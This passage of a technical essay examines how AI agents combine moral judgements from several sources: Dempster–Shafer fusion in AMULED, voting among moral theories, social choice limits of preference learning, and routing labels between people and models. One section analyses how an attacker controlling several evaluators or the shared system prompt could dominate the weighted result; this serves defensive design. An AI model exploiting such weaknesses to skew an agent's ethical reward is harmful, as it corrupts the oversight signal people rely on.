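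For example, one source might assign 0.8 to "up or left" and 0.2 to "any move", while another assigns 0.6 to "up" and 0.4 to "any move". Every pair of sets overlaps, so K is 0. The belief in "up" is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.60. "Up or left" gets 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and "any move" gets the remaining 0.08.

AMULED applies Dempster's rule to k copies of the weighted average, one for each source, rather than to the sources' own vectors. In the example with four sources, combining two copies of the average (0.52, 0.32, 0.16) gives (0.68, 0.26, 0.06). Combining that with the third copy gives (0.79, 0.19, 0.02), and the fourth copy brings the merged result to about (0.87, 0.13, 0.01).

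These steps reduce to a single formula, because AMULED's query asks only for beliefs in single actions. Two single actions overlap only if they are the same action. Combining the average vector m with itself therefore gives each action j a belief proportional to mⱼ × mⱼ, and every further copy multiplies it by mⱼ again. After all k copies:

merged belief in action j = mⱼᵏ / (sum of mᵢᵏ over all actions i)

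The calculation no longer uses sets. It takes a weighted mean, raises it to the power k and rescales the result to sum to 1. Dubey and colleagues then normalise the beliefs again, which changes nothing because they already sum to 1.

### The effect of the power k

Raising the beliefs to a power widens the gaps between them. The table separates this effect from that of the weights.

| Rule | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
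|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Weighted mean | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Plain mean to the fourth power | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Weighted mean to the fourth power (AMULED's rule) | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Dempster's rule on the four original vectors | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.03 |

Most of the rise from 0.45 to 0.87 comes from the power rather than the weights. The power changes only how far the top action leads the others, not the order of the actions, so AMULED's rule always ranks them as the weighted mean does. The size of the lead affects training because the merged beliefs serve as the reward.

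The earlier example on the bottom edge of the milk grid shows how much a small lead can grow. Three of the five sources gave moving up only slightly more belief than moving left, the fourth put almost all its belief on moving right, and the fifth put almost all of its belief on moving left. Xiao's method gives them weights of about 0.26, 0.26, 0.31, 0.05 and 0.12, in that order. The weighted mean puts moving left ahead of moving up by 0.47 to 0.42, and the fifth power widens this lead to 0.62 to 0.38.

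AMULED's rule also gives a more certain result than applying Dempster's rule directly to the original vectors. Direct application multiplies the beliefs of all four sources, so the dissenter's 0.1 for the first action limits the result to 0.69. AMULED's rule averages the vectors first, which reduces the dissenter's influence, and then combines four copies of the average as if four sources all held that view.

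Dempster's rule requires independent sources, as Xiao (2018) notes in *Multi-sensor data fusion based on a generalised belief divergence measure*, a preprint on a related method. Copies of one average are not independent, and this matters more as the panel grows. If the average is (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), the merged belief in the first action is 0.68 with five sources and 0.99 with twenty. Such confidence would be reasonable if twenty judges had each examined the question separately and found weak evidence for the same action, but not if one language model had answered twenty times with the same slight bias.

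A designer could correct for this by using the effective number of judges as the exponent instead of k. Four sources whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.6 independent sources. Raising the weighted mean in the example to the power 1.6 gives (0.62, 0.29, 0.09), which is much less certain than (0.87, 0.13, 0.01).

The conflict K also no longer shows whether the sources disagree. In the example, the first combination has a K of 0.60, although it combines two identical vectors. When all belief is on single actions, K is high whenever the average vector is undecided, whether the sources disagree or are all equally unsure. Dubey and colleagues say the method models conflict explicitly, which is true of the pairwise divergences. A designer who wants to know where the moral clusters disagree needs to save those divergences, because the merged result does not contain them.

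### Ignorance that the query leaves out

Engineers designed these methods for sensors, whose readings can support a set of possibilities rather than a single one. Xiao's preprint includes data from three vibration sensors on a motor that may have an unbalanced rotor, a misaligned rotor or a loose pedestal. At one frequency, the first sensor's reading gave a belief of 0.82 to misalignment. The third sensor's reading gave 0.24 to misalignment and 0.75 to the set of all three faults. The third reading provided little evidence for any particular fault, so it was consistent with the first. Xiao's method merged the three readings into a belief of 0.90 in misalignment.

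Dempster–Shafer theory describes such a reading with two numbers. The *belief* in a possibility counts only the evidence that supports it specifically, and its *plausibility* also counts evidence compatible with it. If a source assigns 0.8 to "up or left", 0.1 to "right" and 0.1 to "any move", its belief in moving up is 0 and its plausibility is 0.9. For moving right, they are 0.1 and 0.2. The gap is wide for moving up because most of the source's evidence supports "up or left" without favouring either.

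In AMULED, each source's belief vector covers only single moves. Belief and plausibility are therefore equal for every action, so indecision between two moves looks the same as certainty that they are equally good.

The loss also changes the effect of a source with no opinion. Under Dempster's rule, a source that assigns all its belief to "any move" leaves the other source's beliefs unchanged. In AMULED, the same source would have to assign equal belief to every move, and averaging would bring the combined beliefs closer to equal.

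A designer could fix this by letting each source assign part of its belief to "cannot tell" or to a group of actions. Xiao's formulas already handle such answers, but the designer would then have to decide how to turn belief in a group into a reward for each action.

### Zadeh's counterexample

In 1979, the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh described a case in which Dempster's rule gives an absurd answer. Two equally reliable doctors examine a patient. One assigns a belief of 0.99 to a brain tumour and 0.01 to meningitis, and the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to meningitis. Meningitis is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, and the conflict between their beliefs is 0.9999. The rule discards this conflict and rescales the remaining 0.0001 to 1, which makes meningitis certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

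Averaging first avoids this. The two doctors get equal weights, so the average is 0.495 for a tumour, 0.495 for concussion and 0.01 for meningitis. Squaring and rescaling leaves the first two at just under 0.5 each and reduces meningitis to 0.0002. The result correctly shows a tie between the doctors' preferred diagnoses. Averaging also ensures that the result is always defined, whereas Dempster's rule applied directly is undefined for two sources that contradict each other completely.

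Other researchers changed the rule itself. *An Improved Multi-Source Data Fusion Method Based on the Belief Entropy* (Wang and Xiao, 2019) describes Ronald Yager's proposal to assign the conflict to the unknown instead of discarding it. For Zadeh's patient, this would leave a belief of 0.9999 in "any of the three". Xiao objects that such changes often make the result depend on the order in which the sources are combined, and do not help if the conflict comes from a broken sensor. An ethical agent, however, could use a large belief in "unknown" as a signal to ask a person.

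Zadeh's result also looks less absurd when the numbers represent how acceptable each party finds each action. Suppose a consequentialist source gives three actions (0.70, 0.29, 0.01) and a deontological one gives them (0.01, 0.29, 0.70). Dempster's rule gives the middle action 0.86, because one of the sources nearly rules out each of the others. Averaging the two sources first, then combining the average with itself by Dempster's rule, gives (0.375, 0.25, 0.375) and ranks the compromise last.

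Which answer is better depends on what the 0.01 means. If it means that the theory forbids the action, the compromise is attractive, and averaging has removed a moral veto. If it means only that the action is unlikely to be the best, there is no veto. AMULED's query is about how likely each action is to be the best, so averaging is suitable, but the answers do not distinguish a forbidden action from a permissible one that is second-best.

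### Which sources gain and lose weight

Sources that agree with more of the others get higher credibility. Suppose five prompts to one model give identical vectors, and one human rater gives a different vector with the same entropy. The human differs from five sources and each prompt differs from only one, so each prompt has five times the human's credibility. Together, the five prompts have 25 times the human's weight. This leaves the human with 1/26 of the total, or about 4%, compared with 17% in a plain mean.

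In general, a group's combined weight is proportional to the square of its size. Against the five prompts, two people who agree would have 4/29 of the weight, or about 14%, and five would have half. A designer who adds human raters to AMULED's table therefore needs either to add about as many raters as there are prompts or to combine the prompts into one row first. Otherwise, the prompts can outweigh the raters and keep them from correcting the model's errors.

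This share does not depend on how far the two groups disagree. If four sources give (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and a fifth gives (0.59, 0.31, 0.10), the fifth has a credibility of 1/17, the same as if it favoured the opposite action. This is harmless here because the vectors are nearly the same, but it shows that the formula lowers a source's credibility for being alone rather than for being far from the others.

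If all the sources give identical vectors, every average divergence is zero and the credibility formula divides by zero. Identical vectors are most likely on easy questions, especially when one language model answers all five prompts in round numbers. The program can use equal weights in such cases. Wang and Xiao's formula avoids the problem by comparing each source with the plain average and using e^(−divergence) instead of the inverse. It also penalises disagreement much less, since each source's credibility always stays above a third of any other's.

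The entropy factor gives more weight to sources that spread their belief more evenly across the options. With only two sources, both have the same average divergence, so entropy alone determines the weights. In AMULED's driving task, a person might assign belief values of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 to steering left, going straight and steering right, while a language model assigns one third to each. With natural logarithms, the model gets a weight of 0.67 and the person 0.33. Dubey and colleagues do not specify the base of the logarithm, and with base 2, which Wang and Xiao use, the model's weight rises to 0.73.

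Wang and Xiao argue that evidence with higher entropy contains more information and conflicts less with the other evidence. They demonstrate their method on two cases, each with five sources, one of them faulty. In the first, four sources supported hypothesis A and the faulty one supported B. Dempster's rule alone assigned most of the belief to C, which no source favoured, while Wang and Xiao's method assigned A a belief of 0.987.

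In both cases, however, the faulty source was the most confident. In the first case, its entropy was 0.26, while the others ranged from 1.36 to 1.61. Credibility lowered its weight only from an equal share of 0.20 to 0.17, and the entropy factor then reduced it to 0.05. If a sensor had failed by giving every fault the same belief, the entropy factor would have raised its weight.

With ethical judges, the factor is useful because it partly offsets the influence of models that are highly confident about almost everything. But it also lowers the weight of sources whose confidence is justified, such as a deontological source that is nearly certain because a rule plainly forbids the action.

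### Protection against a faulty or manipulated source

The best argument for the method is that one faulty source has little effect on the result. Suppose the fourth source in the worked example is faulty and puts all its belief on the third action, reporting (0, 0, 1). A plain mean would raise the belief in that action to 0.33. Xiao's method gives the source a weight of 0.04 and the action an average belief of 0.14, which taking the fourth power then reduces to less than 0.01. The method needs no trusted answers or record of past performance, so it can respond to a source that has only just failed.

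Dubey and colleagues suggest that replacing the language model with several human evaluators would protect the agent's ethics from a malicious actor. Their experiments include no such attack, but the formulas show when the protection would hold. With five evaluators, an attacker who controls one has little influence. Controlling three and making them give identical answers gives the attacker about 69% of the weight if the two honest evaluators also agree with each other, compared with 60% in a plain mean. An attacker who can add evaluators gains even more, because the influence of a group of agreeing evaluators grows with the square of its size.

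The five moral clusters offer weaker protection than five evaluators would, because they all use the same language model. Altering that model, or the system prompt that all five sources receive, alters every source at once and would make an honest human rater the outlier. Ordinary mistakes have the same effect when most sources share them. If sources 1 to 3 in the worked example had all misread the grid and only source 4 had read it correctly, the rule would lower the belief in the correct action from 0.25 to 0.01.

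### From sensors to moral theories

A motor has a particular fault, whether or not the sensors detect it. Engineers can open the motor and check, so they can learn how far to trust each sensor. Xiao notes that they usually do this by comparing a sensor's output with the true value over long use. His 2018 formulas include a separate weight for this knowledge, and he assumes the sensors are equally reliable only when that knowledge is missing. Most sensors also work most of the time, and if they fail for separate reasons, a reading that differs from all the others is probably wrong.

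This reasoning applies to ethical judges when their disagreements come largely from independent mistakes about the situation, such as misread coordinates. It fails when a source disagrees because it applies a different moral theory. A moral theory can change the outcome only when it disagrees with the majority, and weighting by agreement reduces its weight in those cases.

Dubey and colleagues compare the divergence between clusters to sensor noise, and the final step to negotiating a consensus. Comparing divergence to noise means treating a principled objection as a fault. A negotiator with a strong objection could demand a concession, but here a strong objection only lowers the objector's weight. They also say that their experiments weigh the moral clusters equally, but this is true only before the program compares the belief vectors, because the weights it then calculates differ from one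 state to the next.

A designer's credence in a theory should not change in this way. Somebody who gives deontology a credence of 0.5 has no reason to give it less in one cell of the grid than in another. Dubey and colleagues mention that designers could prioritise some clusters through weights, and the simplest way would be to multiply each cluster's weight by its credence. But weighting by agreement would still distort the result. For example, deontology might have a credence of 0.5 and the other four clusters 0.125 each. If those four produce identical vectors and deontology's differs, deontology gets only 20% of the weight, assuming equal entropies.

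If care ethics, virtue ethics and social justice ethics start from different premises but support the same action, their agreement gives a designer who is unsure which theory is right a good reason to choose that action. A mean weighted by credence already reflects this agreement, because each theory adds its own support to the action. Also lowering the weight of a theory that disagrees counts the same agreement twice.

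Like the Dawid–Skene method, Xiao's weights are therefore easier to justify when all the sources apply the same ethical theory. If three language models and two people all answered as consequentialists, the weights could reduce the influence of any source that had misread the scene, while the verdicts of different theories stayed separate.

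## Combining moral theories that share no common scale

Suppose a utilitarian source scores the robot's routes by how much comfort the babies gain, and a deontological source scores them by how many duties the robot breaks. Adding their scores requires an exchange rate between comfort and broken duties, which neither theory provides. A designer who adds the scores anyway is choosing a rate, perhaps only through the units the scores happen to use.

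### Three rules, three winners

The score a theory gives an action is the action's *choiceworthiness*. The best-known rule for combining theories, *maximising expected choiceworthiness*, multiplies each theory's scores by its credence, adds the results for each action and picks the action with the highest total. It treats uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about facts, with credence in place of probability.

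| Theory or rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 (credence 0.6) | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | A |
| Theory 2 (credence 0.4) | 0 | 10 | 8 | B |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 0.60 | 4.00 | 3.68 | B |
| Weighted sum after rescaling to equal variance | 0.00 | −0.46 | 0.46 | C |
| Credence-weighted vote for the top action | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 | A |

Action B has the highest expected choiceworthiness because theory 2's scores cover ten points and theory 1's cover only one. Dividing theory 2's scores by ten would leave its preferences unchanged, but C would then have the highest expected choiceworthiness, at 0.80.

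*Variance normalisation* removes this dependence on units. It subtracts each theory's average score and divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.43 for theory 1 and 4.32 for theory 2. C wins because its score is close to the highest under both theories. But the rescaling assumes that the stakes are equally high under both theories. A theory under which the three actions are almost equally good gets as much influence per unit of credence as one under which two of them are disastrous.

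The vote needs only each theory's top-ranked option, not its scores. It therefore picks A, even though C is nearly as good under theory 1 and far better under theory 2.

### Nash voting and variance voting

Ecoffet and Lehman start from a principle they call *proportional say*, under which a theory's influence should depend on its credence, not on the scale of its scores. They developed two ways to apply it to an agent that makes many decisions in a row.

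In *Nash voting*, each theory has its own neural network and a fixed budget of votes for each episode (one run through the environment). At every step, each network votes for or against each action, with any strength its remaining budget allows. The program multiplies each network's votes by its theory's credence, carries out the action with the highest total and deducts the votes from the budgets. Each network learns to maximise its own theory's score. Training ideally leads to a Nash equilibrium, which gives the method its name, where no network could improve its score by changing only its own votes.

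Ecoffet and Lehman multiply the votes by credence, rather than the budgets, so that splitting a theory into variants doesn't give it more influence when a designer divides ethics into clusters. Suppose each theory's budget equalled its credence, and a vote used up budget equal to the square of its strength. Deontology, with a credence of 0.4, could cast a vote of √0.4 = 0.63 and would lose to utilitarianism, which has a credence of 0.6 and could cast √0.6 = 0.77. If the designer split deontology into two variants with the same preferences and a credence of 0.2 each, they would together cast 2 × √0.2 = 0.89 and win.

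In *variance voting*, the theories cannot choose their votes strategically. The program calculates them:

vote for action a in state s = credence × (Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, ·) over all actions) / σ

Q is the theory's estimate of its total future score after the action, and σ is the square root of the variance of Q across actions, averaged over the states the agent visits. Each theory has one σ for all states, so its votes are stronger in states where more is at stake.

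Ecoffet and Lehman tested the methods in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to hit X people, where X varies from 1 to 10, and the agent can divert it onto a track where it will hit one person. The utilitarian score is −1 for each person harmed. The deontological score counts only harm that the agent causes, so diverting the trolley scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0.

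With X = 5 and equal credences, maximising expected choiceworthiness diverts the trolley, because the utilitarian gain of 4 exceeds the deontological loss of 1. Multiplying the deontological scores by ten reverses the decision. In the experiments, this change of scale affected the weighted sum but not variance voting.

Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence always won, however large X was, because each theory used its whole voting budget on the only decision. Ecoffet and Lehman call this *stakes insensitivity*. It decreased when each episode contained two dilemmas, because the networks then saved votes if X was small in the first. Variance voting took the stakes into account even with one dilemma. In a simplified version with a single choice and X spread evenly from 1 to 10, variance voting diverts the trolley at X = 2 only if the credence in utilitarianism is above 0.84,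 while at X = 10 it only has to be above 0.37.

In a second world, which tested compromise, the side track held two people, and the agent could also stop the trolley by pushing a large man in front of it.

| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Under Nash voting, the agent almost never chose the compromise of diverting the trolley, because the theory with the higher credence could impose its favourite option. The agent occasionally diverted it when the networks trained without knowing which theory they would face. Under variance voting, the agent chose the compromise whenever the credences were fairly close.

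Variance voting failed in a third world, which added a "doomsday" button to the original dilemma. Pressing it scores −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology, so neither theory ever favours it. Yet its presence changed the agent's decision about the trolley under variance voting, though not under Nash voting. If X is always 5, variance voting diverts the trolley when utilitarianism has a credence above 0.5 without the button, but only above 0.89 with it. The button increases the variance of the utilitarian scores more than that of the deontological ones, so dividing by σ shrinks the utilitarian vote on whether to divert the trolley.

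The agent's learning method also mattered. In a fourth world, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the man. Standard Q-learning estimates each theory's future score as if that theory alone determined every later action. Utilitarianism therefore voted strongly for the lie but lost the later vote on pushing, so the agent lied and then did not push the man. Ecoffet and Lehman avoided this by estimating each score from the actions the combined policy takes. A designer who trains a separate value estimate for each moral cluster would need the same precaution.

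Variance voting satisfies *Pareto efficiency*: if every theory prefers one action to another, the agent never chooses the worse one. The doomsday button shows that it violates *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires that adding an option nobody chooses leaves the decision unchanged. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting satisfies independence but violates Pareto efficiency, though they give no proof. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that no deterministic voting rule based on rankings can satisfy both requirements unless one predetermined voter always gets its way. Expected choiceworthiness satisfies both, because adding an action does not change the totals of the others, but it requires a common scale, which these theories lack.

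Choosing a theory at random at each step, with probability equal to its credence, avoids the theorem but creates another danger. If a theory with a credence of 0.1% recommends pressing a doomsday button, the agent has a 63% chance of pressing it within 1,000 decisions.

Ecoffet and Lehman wrote the scores by hand, so the experiments show how the rules behave when the scores are known exactly. Each result comes from one training run in a tiny grid. Nash voting was often unstable in training, and Ecoffet and Lehman constructed a case in which their variance-voting algorithm switches back and forth forever.

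### When a theory with little credence decides everything

A common scale would not solve every problem. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that can enter only one of two rooms. The right room contains one person who will certainly die without help. The left room contains four people or nobody, with equal probability. Under a utilitarian theory, the left room scores −1 and the right room −2, because going left saves two people on average. Under a deontological theory, abandoning a person in plain danger is a grave violation, so the left room scores −10,000 and the right room −1,000.

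The robot has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism, but it goes right because the weighted sums are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right. Deontology would determine the choice even with a credence of one in 9,000. This is the problem of *fanaticism*, in which a theory that almost nobody accepts determines what the agent does because it assigns enormous stakes to the choice.

Variance normalisation gives both theories' scores the same spread, so it would send the robot left. Szabo and colleagues reject this solution because they assume that the scores already share a scale, so the difference in size carries moral information. They propose two other rules. A *trimmed mean* drops the most extreme scores before averaging, and they prove that it is less fanatical than the plain weighted sum. The *weighted median* ranks the scores for each action and takes the one at which the running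 total of credence reaches half, and they prove that this rule is not fanatical at all. Utilitarianism has 99% of the credence here, so the medians are −1 and −2 and the robot goes left.

The median prevents fanaticism by ignoring how extreme the other scores are, even when an extreme theory has substantial support. With only two theories, the median is always the score from the theory with more than half the credence. In the example with actions A, B and C, the median and the vote both pick A.

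A *moral parliament*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009, allows compromise between theories. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain before they vote. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates must act as if the result were a lottery in which each option's chance equals its share of the votes. Otherwise, the delegates of a theory with 60% of the seats would have no reason to bargain.

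In the same example, if the theories' delegates fail to agree, there is a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B. The expected score is then 0.6 under theory 1 and 4 under theory 2. Action C scores 0.8 and 8, so both sides do better by agreeing on C. Delegates compare scores only within their own theory, so the agreement needs no exchange rate, and multiplying theory 2's scores by a thousand would not give it more seats. However, when several compromises would suit everyone better than the lottery, the result depends on the bargaining rules, which the designer has to supply. Nash voting resembles such a parliament, but the theories' delegates compete for influence and cannot make agreements.

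### The scale hidden in a belief vector

AMULED expresses each moral cluster's judgements as probabilities that sum to 1. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a theory's scores, like human ratings, can be converted into probabilities in several ways. The table shows the credence-weighted mean for the example under three of these conversions.

| Conversion | Theory 1: A, B, C | Theory 2: A, B, C | Weighted mean: A, B, C | Choice |
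|---|---|---|---|---|
| All belief on the best action | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.60, 0.40, 0.00 | A |
| Scores divided by their sum | 0.56, 0.00, 0.44 | 0.00, 0.56, 0.44 | 0.33, 0.22, 0.44 | C |
| Exponential conversion, d = 1 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.37 | 0.00, 0.88, 0.12 | 0.27, 0.45, 0.27 | B |

The conversions lead to the same three-way disagreement as the original rules. AMULED queries each source for the best action, so a source that can rank the actions under its theory should put all its belief on one action, which amounts to a vote. A source that instead spreads its belief according to how good the actions are uses a different conversion, and the five clusters may not all use the same one.

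Probabilities share a unit only when they concern the same question. A belief of 0.8 that moving up is best by utilitarian standards and a belief of 0.8 that it is best by deontological standards concern different questions, and neither measures how bad another choice would be under the theory in question.

Asking for probabilities limits fanaticism, because in a weighted mean a theory with a credence of 0.01 can add at most 0.01 to the score of any action. But each theory then has one unit of probability to distribute in every state, whether the robot is about to wake a baby or is crossing an empty corner. Unlike the networks in Nash voting, a theory can't save influence for the decisions that are serious by its standards. A designer can reasonably defend this as a voting rule that gives theories equal influence in every decision. However, how to share influence is an ethical choice, and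 the format of the answers doesn't justify it.

### When the voters are people

People's preferences raise the same difficulty, since there is no common unit for measuring how strongly different people hold them. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, often avoids the difficulty by using only rankings, but Arrow's theorem shows the limits of this approach. Arrow studied rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking. He proved that if such a rule follows unanimous preferences, and its ranking of A against B depends only on how people rank A against B, then it must be a dictatorship, in which the result always follows one particular person's preferences.

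Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, explain that the usual way out is to let other options influence the ranking of A against B. Many rules do this, and they can disagree completely. In an example they give, 23 people rank three options:

| Number of people | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | A | B | C | C |
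| Second choice | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third choice | C | B | A | B | A |

The *Borda count* gives two points for a first place and one for a second. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. *Instant runoff* eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The majorities also form a cycle: A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. *Ranked pairs* drops A's win over B because it is the narrowest, so B comes first. When a designer pools ethical feedback from these people, the winner therefore depends on which rule the designer chooses.

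### Preference learning as a Borda count

Many designers make this choice without knowing it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks options by their Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can give each option any score. Such a model, trained on comparisons from the 23 people, would give C the highest reward, although a majority prefer B to C.

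The result matters most when the data contain *hidden context*, anything that influences the raters' choices but is missing from the model's input. One example is the rater's identity. Another would be the moral theory behind each comparison, if a designer pooled comparisons from AMULED's five clusters to train one reward model.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the effect with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a United States programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant is worth 10 to the poorest 20% of users and −1 to everyone else. Mentioning it is then better on average, with a value of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But the model learns to leave it out, because 80% of the comparisons favour doing so and comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer an option. They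 also proved that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many it has. The ranking learned from comparisons does match the ranking by average value if hidden context affects every option in the same random way.

A Borda count also rewards dishonest rankings. Nine of the 23 people rank B first and C second. If two of them moved C to last place, C would fall to 23 points and B would win with 24.

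Adding an option can also change the winner. Suppose someone adds a near-copy of B that everybody ranks just below B. With four options, a first place earns three points, and B now beats C by 47 to 35. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that language models produce many such near-copies, because they often phrase one answer in several ways. Clips of a robot's behaviour could cause the same problem, because many show almost the same route. One correction gives less weight to options that closely resemble many others, but somebody then has to define how similar two options are.

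Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to train a model that predicts a range of scores for each option instead of one score. They tested it on chatbot data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The replies alone explained 53% of the variation in the predicted scores, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data. The lower figure for the mixed data showed that the ratings also depended on information the model did not have.

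The next test used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one in 25% of cases. A model that predicted a range of scores for each answer, and judged the answer by the lowest 1% of that range, did so in 13%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. Judging by the worst scores protects minorities whose views would have little effect on an average, but it can also let a very small group block an action, much as a fanatical theory can.

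### A reward model that contradicts everyone

The Borda result assumes that the model can score each option freely. Real reward models calculate scores from features of the options, so they can score behaviour no rater has seen. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that when the score is a weighted sum of features, Bradley–Terry learning and a broad family of similar methods can violate Pareto efficiency. These methods can score one option above another even though every rater prefers the second.

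The proof uses three options, a, b and c, and a near-copy of each. A majority rank them a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, and everybody else ranks them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. The two groups agree only that c′ is better than c. Comparisons between options that lie far apart affect the fit most, and they give the first feature a positive weight. Because c′ has slightly less of that feature than c and only a tiny advantage on the second, the model scores c′ lower.

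The same example violates *pairwise majority consistency*. This axiom requires the model to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can produce it. The model could produce the majority's ranking in this example, but once fitted, it ranks c and c′ the other way round.

Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both axioms. It counts how many other options each option beats by majority. It then fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the option with the highest count among those that a weighted sum of features can place there, and it never contradicts a unanimous preference. They did not test the rule in training. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm for the same kind of model. On artificial and real data, this algorithm violates the two axioms less often than Bradley–Terry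 learning, but it does not eliminate the violations.

Other recent methods do not produce a single ranking. A *maximal lottery* chooses among the options at random, with probabilities set so that no other option or lottery would beat it on average in majority comparisons. For the 23 people, it chooses A 27% of the time, B 64% and C, the Borda winner, only 9%. It is less dangerous than picking a voter at random, because it never chooses an option that loses to every other by majority. *Nash learning from human feedback* applies the same idea to whole policies by training a policy to be preferred at least half the time over any alternative.

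Halpern and colleagues report that such lotteries have the best possible worst-case guarantee on how much average welfare is lost by learning only from comparisons. When raters' choices closely track their preferences, the guarantee for Bradley–Terry learning is at least about twice as bad. But the calculation measures everyone's welfare on a scale from 0 to 1 and adds it up, so it assumes that people's preferences share a common unit, which the moral theories lack.

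## Dividing the judging between people and models

The aggregation rules described so far require a judgement from every source on every item. This is rarely practical when some of the sources are people, since a training run may contain hundreds of thousands of states. With *routing*, a program assigns each item to either a person or a model, so the quality of the feedback depends on which items people judge.

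### Choosing a mix of labels in advance

Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, built HyPER, a router that divides the pairwise comparisons used to train reward models between people and a language model. They started with about 10,000 comparisons, each labelled by both people and GPT-4, so they could assemble many training sets from the same comparisons by using the human label for some and GPT-4's for the rest. They trained reward models on such mixes and scored the models on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired replies in which one reply in each pair counts as better.

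A second model then learned to predict the score from a description of the mix. As Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, explains, the description consists of counts, such as how many of the items sent to people had long prompts or two very similar replies. The predictor is a quadratic regression, so the benefit of human labels can level off or reverse. With invented figures, the predicted score might be

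70 + 8n − 2n²

where n is the number of moderately sensitive prompts sent to people, in thousands. The first thousand adds 6 points, the second adds 2, and the third takes 2 away. The value of one more human label therefore depends on how many similar items people have already judged.

The program chooses a mix by simulating many candidates, predicting their scores without training a reward model on each, and keeping the one with the highest predicted score. A designer with a fixed budget would consider only candidates whose human labels fit within it.

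Reward models trained on the chosen mix of human and model labels scored 7% to 13% higher on RewardBench than those trained on either kind alone. Their advantage was 2% to 3% on other benchmarks, where they picked the best of several replies. On the original dataset, a mix with about 37% human labels was enough to outperform human labels alone.

Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern (the degree of discomfort a request causes). Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need a human label, and that the most complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for models.

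The method needs a benchmark, which for an ethical agent would be a set of moral cases with accepted verdicts. Such sets often leave out disputed cases, as ETHICS does, so the predicted score would barely depend on who labelled those cases. Safety concern is also a poor stand-in for moral difficulty, because a polite question about whether to break a promise causes little discomfort but may divide people evenly.

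### Escalating uncertain cases

HyPER fixes the mix of human and model judgements before training, but an agent keeps producing new behaviour as it learns. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) routes each comparison as it comes up. A fast reward model judges most comparisons, and DeepSeek-R1, a slower reasoning model, judges the rest.

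The reward model compares two replies and returns an estimate of how much better the first one is, along with an uncertainty that starts at 1 and grows as the pair becomes less like the training examples. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the program asks DeepSeek-R1 which reply is better or whether they are tied. It converts a tie to a score gap of 0 and a preference to the gap that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for near certainty, which is about 4.6 if near certainty means 99%.

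The table shows how often the combined system picked the reply labelled as better in RewardBench. For comparison, Xu, Lu and colleagues sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1.

| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | All items, by uncertainty | All items, at random | Safety items, by uncertainty | Safety items, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
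| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 89.8% | 89.5% |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 90.0% | 91.6% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 91.1% | 91.1% |

Across all items, escalating 42.5% of the pairs by uncertainty achieved most of the possible gain. On the safety items, which are the closest to ethical ones, random escalation did better than escalation by uncertainty at the two larger budgets. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, escalation by uncertainty did better on safety, scoring 92.7% against 91.6% for random escalation when about 44% of the pairs went to the judge. The clear gains were in mathematics, code and reasoning, where the answer is usually a matter of fact.

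Xu, Lu and colleagues then used the combined system to train a language model. Its win rate on Arena-Hard was 28.1% without the judge, 29.8% when 18.3% of the pairs went to the judge based on uncertainty, and 28.5% when a similar number were chosen at random.

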